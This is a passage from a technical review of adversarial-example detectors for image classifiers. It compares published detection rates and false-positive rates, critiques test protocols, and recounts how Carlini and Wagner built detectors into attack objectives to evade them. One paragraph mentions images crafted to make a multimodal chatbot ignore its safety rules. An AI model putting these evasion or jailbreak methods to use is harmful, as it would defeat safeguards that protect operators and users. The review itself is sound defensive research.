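| Attack | Accuracy | AUC | TPR at the usual threshold | FPR at the usual threshold | TPR at 1% FPR |
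|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.75% | 0.9945 | 97.5% | 4.0% | 91.0% |
| PGD | 97.75% | 0.9956 | 99.5% | 4.0% | 90.5% |
| Auto-PGD | 97.50% | 0.9968 | 99.0% | 4.0% | 89.0% |
| Square | 98.00% | 0.9985 | 99.5% | 3.5% | 98.0% |

The detector's AUC is 0.9968, close to the maximum of 1. It misses only 1% of the auto-PGD examples at its usual threshold, but 11% when the threshold allows only one false alarm per hundred natural images. Of two attacks, the one with the higher AUC can have the lower detection rate, as in the rows for FGSM and auto-PGD.

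The measurement is rough because 1% of 200 natural images is two images. Ben Hmida and Khan also tested their method on malware detectors and report an AUC of 1 and a TPR of zero at an FPR of 1%. Those two figures can't both be right, since an AUC of 1 means some threshold catches every attack without a false alarm. Ben Hmida and Khan warn that the TPR at this FPR becomes unstable when the scores separate perfectly, and advise reading it together with the other measures.

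### Statistics of the image alone

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, ignore the classifier. Their detector computes 51 numbers from the image:

- Nine describe how the image's energy is spread over coarse and fine detail.
- Thirty-nine describe how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel and in which directions.
- Two describe edges and texture.
- One uses the maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far the image lies from a set of natural ones.

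A small classifier then decides whether the image is natural. Yang and colleagues tried an SVM, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

XGBoost, trained and tested on CW examples, reached an accuracy of 99.70% and an AUC of 0.9998. The paper gives no TPR or FPR, but with equal numbers of natural and attacked images, an error rate of 0.3% means a TPR of at least 99.4% and an FPR of at most 0.6%.

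These rates are much better than the 2017 re-tests would suggest. Even a neural network trained on whole CIFAR-10 images did poorly in those tests, and a few dozen summary statistics contain far less information. Larger photographs might make detection easier. The main text of *FeatureLens* doesn't give the CW version, κ, the average distortion or the classifier that the attack was meant to fool, so the improvement is hard to explain.

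Another experiment by Yang and colleagues makes their CW result harder to explain. They tested images altered to make a chatbot that accepts pictures ignore its safety rules. Accuracy was 86.8% with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel and 98.2% with changes of unlimited size. If larger changes are easier to detect, CW examples should be among the hardest, because CW changes on ImageNet are usually well below 16/255. The comparison is loose because this experiment and the CW one used different attacks and amounts of data, but it raises the possibility that the detector was responding to something other than the attack.

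Differences in file handling are one possible explanation. Photographs are usually stored compressed, which removes fine detail. If the natural images in such a test are resized or saved differently from the attacked ones, a detector that measures fine detail can separate the two without detecting the attack itself. The blank borders of MNIST images led to a similar mistake in 2017. An easy check would be to run natural images through the same code with an attack that changes nothing and see whether the detector still accepts them.

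### Measuring a chip's power use

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) detects attacks on small classifiers that run on microcontrollers, the cheap chips inside household devices and sensors. A chip's power draw depends slightly on the numbers it is processing. An adversarial example produces unusual activations, so it should also produce an unusual pattern of power use. The device's owner can measure this pattern without access to the classifier's code.

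Paul and Zuzak put a small resistor in the chip's power supply and record the voltage across it while the last layer runs. A filter keeps only the frequency at which the chip does its calculations. For each class, they choose one natural recording as a template and calculate how strongly about 100 others correlate with it. The detector then correlates each new input's recording with the template for the predicted class. It flags the input if a t-test puts the probability of a correlation that far from the natural average below 0.00001.

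Paul and Zuzak give the textbook t-test formula, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of the sample size. If the sample were the 100 natural recordings, the detector would flag anything more than about 0.47 standard deviations from the average, including roughly 64% of natural inputs. They report no false alarms, so they presumably treated the new recording as a sample of one, which raises the limit to about 4.7 standard deviations. Natural inputs would almost never exceed that limit.

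Paul and Zuzak tested their detector on two types of microcontroller, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Speech Commands, a collection of short spoken words. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and all three versions of CW. Out of 318,400 natural and attacked inputs, the detector missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. Paul and Zuzak report a detection rate of 99.984%, which implies about 250,000 attacked inputs and 68,000 natural ones. With no false alarms on that many natural inputs, the true FPR under the same conditions is probably below 0.005%.

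Paul and Zuzak combine the three attacks in these totals. But even if CW examples made up only a tenth of the attacked inputs and accounted for all 40 misses, the detector would still have caught more than 99.8% of the CW examples.

The CW attack in these tests differs from the original in two ways that may matter. Paul and Zuzak fixed the constant c at values from 0.1 to 1.0 instead of searching for the smallest value that worked, which probably made many of their perturbations larger than necessary. They also write the loss in terms of the model's output, while Carlini and Wagner use logits. If this output is a list of probabilities, Paul and Zuzak used a variant that often failed in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

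The loss used to test AdvScan corresponds to κ = 0, which may help the detector considerably. With this setting, the true class and the target class have almost equal scores in the last layer, where AdvScan measures, whereas in a typical natural image one class scores far higher than the rest. A higher κ would make the last layer look more like that of a natural image. By the same reasoning, natural images whose top two classes score almost equally should sometimes raise false alarms, but none did, which is surprising for CIFAR-10.

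The power pattern changes with the chip, the classifier and the age of the device, so the owner has to collect new natural recordings after any substantial change. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that the detector cannot tell an attack from a hardware fault.

### The figures side by side

The table gives the CW results for each method. "Derived" marks a rate calculated from accuracy on equal numbers of natural and attacked images.

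| Detector | Dataset | CW version | κ | TPR | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime quantization | CIFAR-10 | not stated | 0 | 96.33% | 2.4% (derived) | not stated |
| Prime quantization, trained on FGSM and PGD | CIFAR-10 | not stated | 0 | 100% | 5% (derived) | not stated |
| Feature squeezing, run by Kaul and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | not stated | 0 | 93.20% | 21.2% (derived) | not stated |
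| Mahalanobis distance, run by Kaul and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | not stated | 0 | 59.90% | 12.8% (derived) | not stated |
| FeatureLens, XGBoost trained on CW | not stated in main text | not stated in main text | not stated in main text | at least 99.4% (derived) | at most 0.6% (derived) | 0.9998 |
| FeatureLens, XGBoost trained on PGD | not stated in main text | not stated in main text | not stated in main text | at least 83.2% (derived) | at most 16.8% (derived) | 0.998 |
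| AdvScan | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Speech Commands | L0, L2, L-infinity | 0 | 99.984%, all attacks together | 0% | not stated |
| NeuroTrace | CIFAR-10 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

These figures are good evidence that each detector separates its authors' natural images from their CW examples when the attacker is unaware of the detector. They cannot be used to rank the detectors, because no two groups used the same combination of classifier, attack settings and FPR. For example, FeatureLens has a higher detection rate than the prime-quantization detector, but the perturbations in its CW examples might have been several times larger.

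Every κ listed in the table is zero. Feature squeezing and LID both missed far more CW examples on CIFAR-10 when κ was higher. Nobody has shown that the newer detectors share this weakness, but none of these papers reports detection rates over a range of κ, although that experiment would be easy to run. Kaul and colleagues, and Paul and Zuzak, also tested against attackers who know about the detector, which is a harder test than any in the table.

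### From known attacks to unknown ones

A detector in use may be exposed to attacks it was not trained on. Yang and colleagues tested detectors trained only on gradient attacks against CW, and detectors trained on CW against other attacks. They included two rival methods, Attack as Detection (AaD), which measures how much effort it takes to change an image's label, and HSGL, which compares which neurons are active. All the figures below are accuracies on equal numbers of natural and attacked images.

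| Detector | Trained and tested on CW | Trained on PGD, tested on CW | Trained on CW, tested on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureLens, SVM | 98.40% | 98.00% | 98.35% |
| FeatureLens, neural network | 99.50% | 95.75% | 99.30% |
| FeatureLens, XGBoost | 99.70% | 91.60% | 99.35% |
| AaD | 89.98% | 83.74% | 83.10% |
| HSGL | 98.42% | 82.38% | 83.21% |

XGBoost is the best of the three FeatureLens classifiers at detecting CW when they are trained on CW examples, but the order reverses when they are trained only on PGD, and XGBoost becomes the worst. It probably learned details of PGD that CW doesn't share, while the SVM learned a simpler boundary that works for both attacks. Testing only on attacks used in training would therefore have favored XGBoost, even though it transfers worst to CW.

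XGBoost could still tell CW examples from natural images after training on PGD. Its AUC on CW was 0.998, so almost every CW example scored as more suspicious than almost every natural image, but the threshold was in the wrong place. The same detector made errors on only 0.15% of images in the PGD test, and a new attack does not change the scores of natural images. If its FPR stayed that low, nearly all the new errors were misses, and the detector caught only about 83% of the CW examples. Lowering the threshold would catch most of the missed examples, but a defender who has never seen a CW example cannot know how far to lower it.

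The neural network and XGBoost transferred better from CW to PGD than from PGD to CW, an asymmetry like the one Metzen and colleagues found in 2017. HSGL, however, lost about 15 points in both directions. Training on CW helped less with attacks unlike either CW or PGD. All three FeatureLens classifiers were between 86% and 90% accurate on DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial photographs.

Kaul and colleagues trained their detector on FGSM and PGD and tested it on CW. It detected every CW example, and its accuracy of 97.5% was slightly higher than in the main experiment. However, their figures imply a false positive rate of 5% in the CW test and 11% in the Square attack test, although the same detector should have the same rate on natural images whatever the attack. The published rates fit a test with only 100 natural and 100 attacked images, which would explain the variation. With 100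 examples, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of about 96%, so the result shows that the detector transfers well but not that it performs better on unknown attacks.

They also applied the detector to CW examples made for a different network. It caught 97% of them at an FPR of 6% or 7%. Feature squeezing caught 91% in this test, but it also flagged 44% of natural images.

Ben Hmida and Khan's transfer test has even less data. They divided their attacks into those that use the classifier's gradients and those that only submit inputs and observe outputs, then trained NeuroTrace on one group and tested it on the other. The TPR at an FPR of 1% was between 93% and 100%. But all the rates in this test are consistent with 30 natural and 30 attacked images per attack. With 30 natural images, the lowest FPR above zero is 3.3%, so the test can't measure performance at 1%. NeuroTrace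 also had higher detection rates than CIGA, an older detector that also uses graphs, but this may be due to training, since they trained NeuroTrace on attacked images and CIGA learns only from natural ones.

AdvScan sets its threshold from natural recordings alone, without examples of FGSM, PGD or CW, so its detection rates do not depend on how well training on one attack transfers to another. Feature squeezing has the same advantage. Such methods usually detect a given attack less often than detectors trained on it, but Paul and Zuzak's results show no sign of this, at least for the small classifiers they tested.

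## Comparing detectors under one protocol and at one false positive rate

To rank detectors fairly, a tester has to run them on the same classifier and the same adversarial examples, and set each threshold so that every detector flags the same share of natural images. A few research groups have met the first two conditions, but rarely the third. Without it, one detector can look better than another just because it raises more false alarms.

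### Eight detectors on the same attacks

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, tested eight detectors on four datasets with a common set of attacks. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet (64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes). Their classifiers were 98.7% accurate on MNIST, 89.1% on CIFAR-10, 95.0% on SVHN and about 65% on Tiny ImageNet. All the attacks were untargeted, and none was designed to evade the detectors. The detection rates include only adversarial examples that fooled the classifier.

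They also published their code and opened a website where other researchers could add results. No newer benchmark of this kind appears to have replaced it. The FeatureLens and prime-quantization papers, for example, each report their own comparison, with different rivals and settings.

Four of the eight detectors are feature squeezing, MagNet, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), and Feinman and colleagues' combination of density and dropout scores. The other four are:

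- Natural scene statistics (NSS) computes 18 numbers that image-quality researchers use to recognise distorted pictures, and gives them to a support vector machine (SVM).
- Deep neural rejection (DNR) trains three SVMs on the outputs of different layers of the classifier and a fourth on their combined results. It flags an image if the fourth SVM isn't confident of any class.
- Selective and feature-based adversarial detection (SFAD) has a similar structure, but uses neural networks that can decline to answer. It also flags an image if their label differs from the classifier's.
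- Neural-network invariant checking (NIC) learns which activations natural images produce in each layer and how one layer's activations lead to the next. It flags images that don't fit.

LID and the density-dropout detector need adversarial examples for training. Aldahdooh's group trained each one separately for every attack, using 70% of the test images, and measured detection on the other 30%. They trained NSS on PGD examples and the remaining five detectors on natural images alone.

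The basic CW attack in these tests was the L-infinity version, run for 200 iterations with κ = 0. The classifier still labeled 39% of the MNIST images and 21% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly after the attack, although Carlini and Wagner's own L-infinity attack had succeeded on every image. The tests don't include the standard L2 attack at κ = 0, which most of the other evidence on detectors is based on.

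The table gives the share of CW examples that each detector caught, with its false positive rate (FPR) in brackets. The last column gives the estimated true positive rate (TPR) on CIFAR-10 at a common FPR of 5%, again assuming that natural and adversarial scores form bell curves of equal width.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, rough TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
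| SFAD | 98.2% (10.8%) | 87.7% (10.9%) | 87.1% (11.0%) | 68.1% (16.4%) | 77% |
| LID | 64.4% (3.9%) | 64.5% (20.6%) | 43.4% (12.0%) | 0% (0%) | 33% |
| NIC | 100% (10.1%) | 61.7% (10.1%) | 85.8% (10.0%) | 100% (10.1%) | 47% |
| Feature squeezing | 98.4% (5.3%) | 56.2% (5.1%) | 67.0% (5.1%) | 24.8% (5.3%) | 56% |
| DNR | 58.0% (10.0%) | 44.2% (10.0%) | 46.2% (10.0%) | not tested | 30% |
| NSS | 2.5% (0%) | 27.5% (6.6%) | 11.0% (0.5%) | 32.4% (21.8%) | 23% |
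| Density and dropout | 42.8% (0.7%) | 21.1% (4.5%) | 55.1% (8.7%) | 0% (0%) | 22% |
| MagNet | 40.6% (0.2%) | 13.2% (0.8%) | 8.3% (0.5%) | 7.9% (0.9%) | 37% |

MagNet's row shows how the estimate works. MagNet flagged 0.77% of natural CIFAR-10 images, so its threshold lies 2.42 standard deviations above the average natural score. It flagged 13.2% of CW examples, so the same threshold lies 1.12 standard deviations above the average CW score. The two averages are therefore 1.30 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flagged 5% of natural images would lie 1.64 standard deviations above the natural average and 0.34 above the CW average, so it would flag about 37% of CW examples.

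On CIFAR-10, LID has the second-highest detection rate and MagNet has the lowest. At a common false positive rate, MagNet would probably rank fourth and LID fifth. LID flagged one natural image in five, which accounts for much of its high detection rate. Feature squeezing would also rank above NIC.

SFAD leads on CIFAR-10 either way, but Aldahdooh and colleagues developed it themselves, so its rates are not independent evidence. They presumably knew more about tuning it than about tuning the other seven detectors.

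Some of the Tiny ImageNet results look like faults in the test. LID and the density-dropout detector flagged no images, natural or adversarial, so their training had evidently failed. NIC flagged 100% of the examples from all 21 attacks and settings, including rotated pictures and pictures with only a few altered pixels, and 10% of natural images. As with FeatureLens, it may have been responding to a difference in how the code handled natural and adversarial images.

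### CW examples are harder for some detectors and easier for others

In the feature-squeezing experiments, CW examples were easier to catch than FGSM ones, while in the 2017 re-tests they were harder. The same split appears within the common test. These are the CIFAR-10 detection rates, with the FPR in brackets where it varies by attack:

| Detector | PGD, limit 8/255 | CW L-infinity, κ = 0 | High-confidence CW, 8/255 | High-confidence CW, 16/255 |
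|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 8.2% | 56.2% | 68.3% | 44.3% |
| SFAD | 29.5% | 87.7% | 57.8% | 33.9% |
| NIC | 100% | 61.7% | 75.2% | 71.4% |
| LID | 94.4% (1.8%) | 64.5% (20.6%) | 44.6% (15.0%) | 65.5% (19.3%) |
| Density and dropout | 92.3% (1.0%) | 21.1% (4.5%) | 37.3% (6.3%) | 29.7% (4.0%) |

Whether CW is a hard test depends on what the detector measures. Feature squeezing and SFAD catch far more CW examples than PGD examples. Feature squeezing looks for unstable predictions, and SFAD looks partly for low-confidence ones. A CW example at κ = 0 barely crosses the decision boundary, so its prediction is likely to be both unstable and low in confidence. NIC, LID and the density score compare activations with those of natural images. PGD probably moves the activations further than CW does, because it changes the image as much as its limit allows.

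Higher confidence helps the attacker most against SFAD, whose detection rate falls from 88% to 34%. The results for feature squeezing are less regular. However, the high-confidence attack differs from the basic one in more than the confidence parameter κ. Aldahdooh and colleagues call it an L2 attack in one place but say it minimises L-infinity distance in another. With the perturbation limit of 8/255, it left the classifier 46.5% accurate, so the detection rates in that column cover only about half of the images.

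### MagNet and a matched comparison

MagNet, a detector by Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen, uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on natural images should rebuild new natural images well but fail to reproduce an adversarial change. MagNet flags an image if the average difference between its pixels and the rebuilt ones exceeds a threshold. It can also compare the classifier's probabilities for the input and the rebuilt image, similar to how feature squeezing compares them for the input and a filtered image.

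Suppose an autoencoder reproduces natural images to within 0.02 per pixel value on average, and MagNet flags any image that differs from its reconstruction by more than 0.03 on the same measure. If an attack changes every pixel value by 0.1 and the autoencoder removes the change completely, the difference will be at least 0.08 and MagNet will detect the attack. If a CW attack changes pixel values by only 0.005 on average, the difference will be at most 0.025 and MagNet will miss it.

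MagNet has a second defence for such cases. It gives the classifier the rebuilt image instead of the original, and rebuilding may have removed a small adversarial change. Meng and Chen therefore report how often MagNet either flags an image or corrects its label. This is a reasonable measure of the whole system, but it will usually be higher than the detection rate. Aldahdooh's group measured detection alone, using two autoencoders and the pixel difference, and give this as the reason their rates differ from the original ones.

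MagNet also ran at a lower FPR than intended. Its threshold was meant to give an FPR of 5% on CIFAR-10 but flagged only 0.77% of natural images in the test, so some of MagNet's misses are due to the threshold.

MagNet's results also suggest that some of the CW L-infinity examples in these tests changed the image by more than 16 brightness levels. On CIFAR-10, MagNet caught 13.2% of those examples. It caught every FGSM example with a step of 32/255, but only 3.1% at 16/255 and 0.7% at 8/255, about as often as it flagged natural images. Carlini and Wagner's own attack needed about 3 levels on average for a random target. A short run of 200 iterations could explain both the large changes and the attack's failures in these tests.

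When Xu and colleagues tightened feature squeezing's threshold on CIFAR-10 to lower its false positive rate from 4.93% to MagNet's 1.28%, its detection rate fell from 84.5% to 61.9%. MagNet detected 50.5%, so feature squeezing's lead shrank from 34 percentage points to 11.4, and about two-thirds of the original lead had come from allowing more false alarms.

On MNIST, MagNet did better than feature squeezing. This fits MagNet's method, since digits are easy to reconstruct and attacks on them need large changes. All these rates combine several attacks, so they show the effect of the threshold more clearly than which detector is better against CW.

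### DEEPSEC and the dispute over its results

DEEPSEC (Ling et al., 2019) was an earlier attempt to put many attacks and defences, including three detectors, on one platform. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) concludes that researchers should disregard DEEPSEC's main results except as evidence of how well attacks transfer between models.

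Carlini examined DEEPSEC's code for four attacks and one defence and found a significant flaw in each. In DEEPSEC's results, FGSM with a step of 0.3 fooled the MNIST classifier 30.4% of the time, whereas Carlini's version fooled the same classifier 66% of the time. His main objection is that Ling and colleagues made all the attacks on undefended classifiers and then replayed them on defended ones. For a detector that leaves the classifier unchanged, this tests only an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, which is a weak test but still informative.

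His objection to averages matters more for detectors because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. A defender therefore needs to know the lowest detection rate as well as the average. In Aldahdooh's main tests, feature squeezing caught an average of 43.9% of adversarial examples across the 18 CIFAR-10 attacks and settings, but only 0.2% of PGD examples with a perturbation limit of 16/255. NIC's average was 78.7% and its lowest rate was 43.6%.

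Carlini also criticises tests that allow changes of 0.5 or more to every pixel, because changes that large can turn any image solid grey. The same criticism applies to the stronger of the two high-confidence CW attacks in Aldahdooh's MNIST tests, which allows changes of up to 128/255, just over 0.5. Six of the eight detectors caught more than 99% of those examples, but CW attacks are known for much smaller changes.

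In an unfinished draft, Carlini accuses Ling and colleagues of choosing a different threshold for each attack, which would be unfair because a defender has to choose a threshold before knowing the attack. His evidence is their statement that they tuned their parameters to give all the detection methods a similar false positive rate. That statement is about matching detectors with one another and doesn't show that the threshold changed with the attack. This may be why he dropped the complaint from the published critique, which doesn't discuss detection thresholds.

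The draft's other point about thresholds is stronger. The FPRs ranged from 1.5% to 9.0% despite the attempt to equalise them. Carlini calls it meaningless to compare TPRs when the FPRs differ by a factor of six. This goes slightly too far, because a detector with both a higher TPR and a lower FPR is better at those settings. But if its TPR and FPR are both higher, the comparison doesn't show which detector is better.

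### Which examples count, and what the detector has already seen

Detection rates can also differ because testers count different examples. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected 84.5% of successful attacks but few of the failed ones. Counting equal numbers of both would have lowered its detection rate to about 53%.

Leaving out failed attacks is usually right, but there are reasons to report them separately. Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker may need many attempts against an online service, and an operator who notices the failed ones can identify the attacker before one succeeds. A detector that flags failed attempts would therefore be useful, even though each one is harmless.

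Counting only successful attacks also determines which images remain in the test. Carlini gives an example from DEEPSEC with two attacks aimed at the least likely class. The single-step attack appears to fool one defended classifier 39% of the time, and the much stronger many-step attack only 16.3%. However, the 39% covers only the 134 images out of 1,000 on which the single-step attack had already fooled the undefended classifier, while the 16.3% covers all 1,000.

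Aldahdooh and colleagues made CW examples on a substitute network and tried them on the original CIFAR-10 classifier. Feature squeezing caught 29.6% of the examples that still fooled the classifier, compared with 56.2% of those made directly on it. This drop may reflect a similar selection effect as well as the change in attack. Examples that fool both networks have probably gone further past the decision boundary than most, and feature squeezing is worst at catching such examples.

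LID is retrained for each attack it is tested on, so its FPR on CIFAR-10 ranges from 0% to 24.7%. Its 67.1% detection rate is therefore an average over 18 detectors, each matched in advance to the right attack. A defender could run all 18 and flag an image whenever any of them did, but the combined FPR would be at least 24.7% and probably much higher.

NSS was evaluated without such matching. Trained on PGD examples, it caught every FGSM example on MNIST but only 2.5% of the CW L-infinity ones, with no false alarms in either test. The absence of false alarms suggests that its threshold was very strict, so a looser one might have caught more of the CW examples.

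### What a perfect score on fifty images means

Many published detection rates rest on small samples. Each of the feature-squeezing rates, for example, comes from about 50 images. Suppose a detector catches 50 CW examples out of 50. If its true detection rate is p, the probability of this result is p⁵⁰. The usual 95% interval includes every p for which that probability is at least 2.5%:

p⁵⁰ ≥ 0.025, so p ≥ 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929

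A perfect score on 50 examples is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 93%. With 500 examples, the lower limit would be 99.3%. Chance could also easily explain a small difference between detectors tested on 50 examples, such as one catching 48 and another 45.

The FPR needs many more images, because it is usually close to zero. To measure an FPR of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

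n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 9,500

natural images. The test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 have 10,000 each, so they are just large enough, provided that the tester doesn't also use them to train the detector or set its threshold.

These intervals assume that the attack gives the same result each time. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the attack's success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If the results are normally distributed, two runs would differ by nearly 8 points on average. Ling and colleagues published no error bars, so readers could not tell which differences between attacks were larger than the variation between runs.

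### False alarms when attacks are rare

Test sets usually contain about as many adversarial images as natural ones, but a real system may receive very few attacks. If 100 of every million inputs are adversarial, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% catches 95 attacks and also flags about 50,000 of the 999,900 natural inputs. Only about one alarm in 530 is then a real attack.

At an FPR of 1% and the same TPR, there are about 10,000 false alarms. This is a large improvement, but still only one alarm in 106 is real.

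In practice, lowering the FPR also lowers the TPR. Applied to the same million inputs, the two feature-squeezing thresholds on CIFAR-10 would give:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR of 4.93% | 84.5 | 15.5 | about 49,300 |
| FPR of 1.28% | 61.9 | 38.1 | about 12,800 |

The looser threshold catches about 23 more attacks but raises about 36,500 more false alarms, or roughly 1,600 for each additional attack. That might be acceptable if a false alarm only makes a user take another photograph, but not if an employee has to review each one. The right threshold therefore depends on how common attacks are and how serious each kind of mistake is, and a benchmark can't determine either.

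For half of all alarms to be real at a TPR of 95%, the detector could raise only 95 false alarms per million inputs, an FPR of about 0.01%. A test set of 10,000 natural images is too small to confirm an FPR that low. Even if the detector flagged none of them, its true FPR could be as high as 0.037%, or about 370 false alarms per million inputs.

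## Experiments with attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows about a detector can search for an image that gets the wrong label and also passes the detector. Carlini and Wagner did this in their 2017 re-tests by building the detectors into the same L2 attack they had run on classifiers without detectors. They and other researchers have since attacked feature squeezing, MagNet, the noise test and several newer detectors in similar ways. Nearly all of these detectors missed most attacks, though often only after the attacker had found a suitable way to express the goal of passing the detector.

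### Building the detector into the objective

The ordinary CW attack minimises the squared distance plus c times a loss that reaches zero when the target class draws level. Let D(x) be the detector's score, shifted so that the detector flags an image when D(x) is above zero. The obvious extension adds a second penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) + d · max(D(x + δ), 0)

The attacker now has to balance three terms with two constants, and the attack needs D to have a usable gradient. If D stays nearly flat until the image is close to passing the detector, the attack has the same problem that probabilities caused in the original loss.

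When the detector is itself a neural network, Carlini and Wagner avoid the second constant by merging the detector and the classifier into a single function G, which has one extra class for adversarial images. If the classifier has N real classes with logits Z(x)ᵢ, then

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the N real classes, and G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1) · max Z(x)ⱼ

Suppose the real logits are 4, 2 and 1. If D is 0.5, the extra logit is 1.5 × 4 = 6, which is the largest, so G labels the image adversarial. If D is −0.5, the extra logit is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so G picks the first class. As long as the largest real logit is positive, any image that G puts in a real class has passed the detector, so the attacker can run the standard CW attack on G. The product keeps the extra logit on roughly the same scale as the others, so one value of c can work throughout the search.

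This attack succeeded on every MNIST image against Gong and colleagues' binary classifier, though the average L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 2.31. The outlier-class detector is part of the classifier itself, so Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly. They again succeeded every time, with a distortion of 2.26. On CIFAR-10, each detector raised the distortion by less than 5%.

### Two attacks on the dropout score

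The dropout detector flags an image if the classifier's probabilities vary too much when random parts of the network are switched off. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the same function G, using the variance minus the threshold as the detector's score. The detector still caught 60% of the examples, compared with 75% of CW examples on MNIST when the attack ignored the detector. Knowing about the detector seemed to help the attacker very little, and a researcher who stopped there could have reported that the detector withstands an informed attacker.

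Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the fact that the detector computes the variance from probabilities instead of logits. This makes the score's slope change by orders of magnitude during the search, so no single value of c works.

In their second attack, they left the variance out of the objective. They sampled K copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and added up the ordinary CW loss for all of them:

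f′(x′) = f₁(x′) + f₂(x′) + … + f_K(x′)

If every copy gives the target label, new random copies will very probably give it too, and the variance will be low. At κ = 0, each copy's loss cannot fall below zero, so a large lead in one copy cannot offset a shortfall in another. For example, if the target class trails by 1 in one copy and leads by 3 in a second, the total loss is 1 and the attack continues. Averaging the two margins would give the target class a lead of 1, and the image would wrongly appear ready.

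With this loss, 98% of the attacks fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Neither the detector nor its threshold had changed.

The successful attack on the dropout detector needed larger changes than usual. On MNIST the distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68. On CIFAR-10 it reached 1.1, which Carlini and Wagner describe as five times the baseline. It is 6.5 times the 0.169 they give elsewhere for an undefended network, so they may have used a different baseline here. A distortion of 1.1 equals about five brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, which they judge entirely imperceptible. They explain the increase by comparing the task to transfer, since an example that fools many incomplete versions of a network must be about as robust as one that fools a different network. Dropout is the only one of the ten detectors they do not consider completely broken.

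### What it costs to pass the 2017 detectors

Since almost every detector-aware attack succeeded, Carlini and Wagner compare the detectors by how much distortion an attacker needs.

| Detector | Dataset | Distortion without detector | Distortion with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate binary classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
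| PCA of the image | MNIST | 2.05 | evaded, no figure |
| Classifier on first PCA patterns | MNIST | not stated | up to nearly 3 times as much |
| Density score | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout score | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout score | CIFAR-10 | not stated | 1.1 |
| Mean blur | not stated | not stated | no increase |
| Cascade on inner layers | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | plain CW was enough | plain CW was enough |
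| MMD test on batches | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | plain CW was enough | plain CW was enough |

The density score was the most expensive to evade, although Carlini and Wagner give that distinction to dropout. They added a penalty on the logarithm of the density K:

max( −log K(x′) − ε, 0 )

Carlini and Wagner set ε to the median of −log K on the training images. An adversarial image that avoids this penalty looks more typical of its false class than half the training images do of their true one. To catch it, the defender would have to lower the detector's threshold so far that it also rejected about half of all natural images. The attack first fooled the classifier alone and then adjusted the result until it passed the detector, so that each stage could use its own c. At a distortion of 3.81, or about 35 brightness levels per pixel, they concede that people begin to notice the changes.

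The threefold increase for the PCA classifier is only relative to a similar fully connected network that uses all the patterns. Almost any undefended convolutional network, whose layers apply the same small filters across the whole image, is harder to attack than even the most robust version of the PCA classifier. When Carlini and Wagner combined PCA with a convolutional network, the increase disappeared.

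Attacking the blurring defence, which had defeated 80% of plain CW examples, required no special loss function. Averaging each 3 by 3 block is the same as adding a layer to the front of the network, so the attack targeted the blurred classifier directly.

### Hiding the detector's parameters

A defender can try to keep the detector's details secret. Carlini and Wagner simulated this for the outlier-class detector by giving the attacker one half of the training data and the defender the other. The attacker trained a substitute network and made adversarial examples against it. These fooled the defender's network 98% of the time at a distortion of 5.3, while the same success rate against an undefended network required 5.1. The attacker needed most of this distortion because it didn't know the classifier, and the detector added very little.

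Dropout examples transferred to a separately trained network 90% of the time, and 98% of the time with 15% more distortion. For the density score, an attacker with only 5% of the training data did as well as one who knew everything, because the original attack already used only 100 randomly chosen training images.

MagNet's designers relied on this kind of secrecy. They assumed that an attacker knows the classifier but not the autoencoders that check and rebuild each image, and proposed training several and picking one at random. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that beat all of them at once:

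minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · Σ f(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Here Rⱼ(x′) is autoencoder j's reconstruction of the image, Dⱼ is the corresponding detector's score and τⱼ is its threshold. They searched for c and d together and set κ to 1 to improve transfer. Then they tested the images on a MagNet system with 16 different autoencoders.

| Dataset | Distortion without MagNet | Distortion with MagNet | Success against MagNet |
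|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 100% |

The attackers' own detectors flagged 1% of natural images, while the defender's flagged 0.1%. Practicing against stricter detectors gave the attack a safety margin. However, the success rates apply to a very lenient detector, and a defender willing to flag 5% of natural images would probably have caught more of the adversarial examples. Keeping MagNet secret still offered little protection, because an attacker could train a good enough copy.

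### Feature squeezing and its designers' reply

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked an early version of feature squeezing that combined colour rounding with a median filter.

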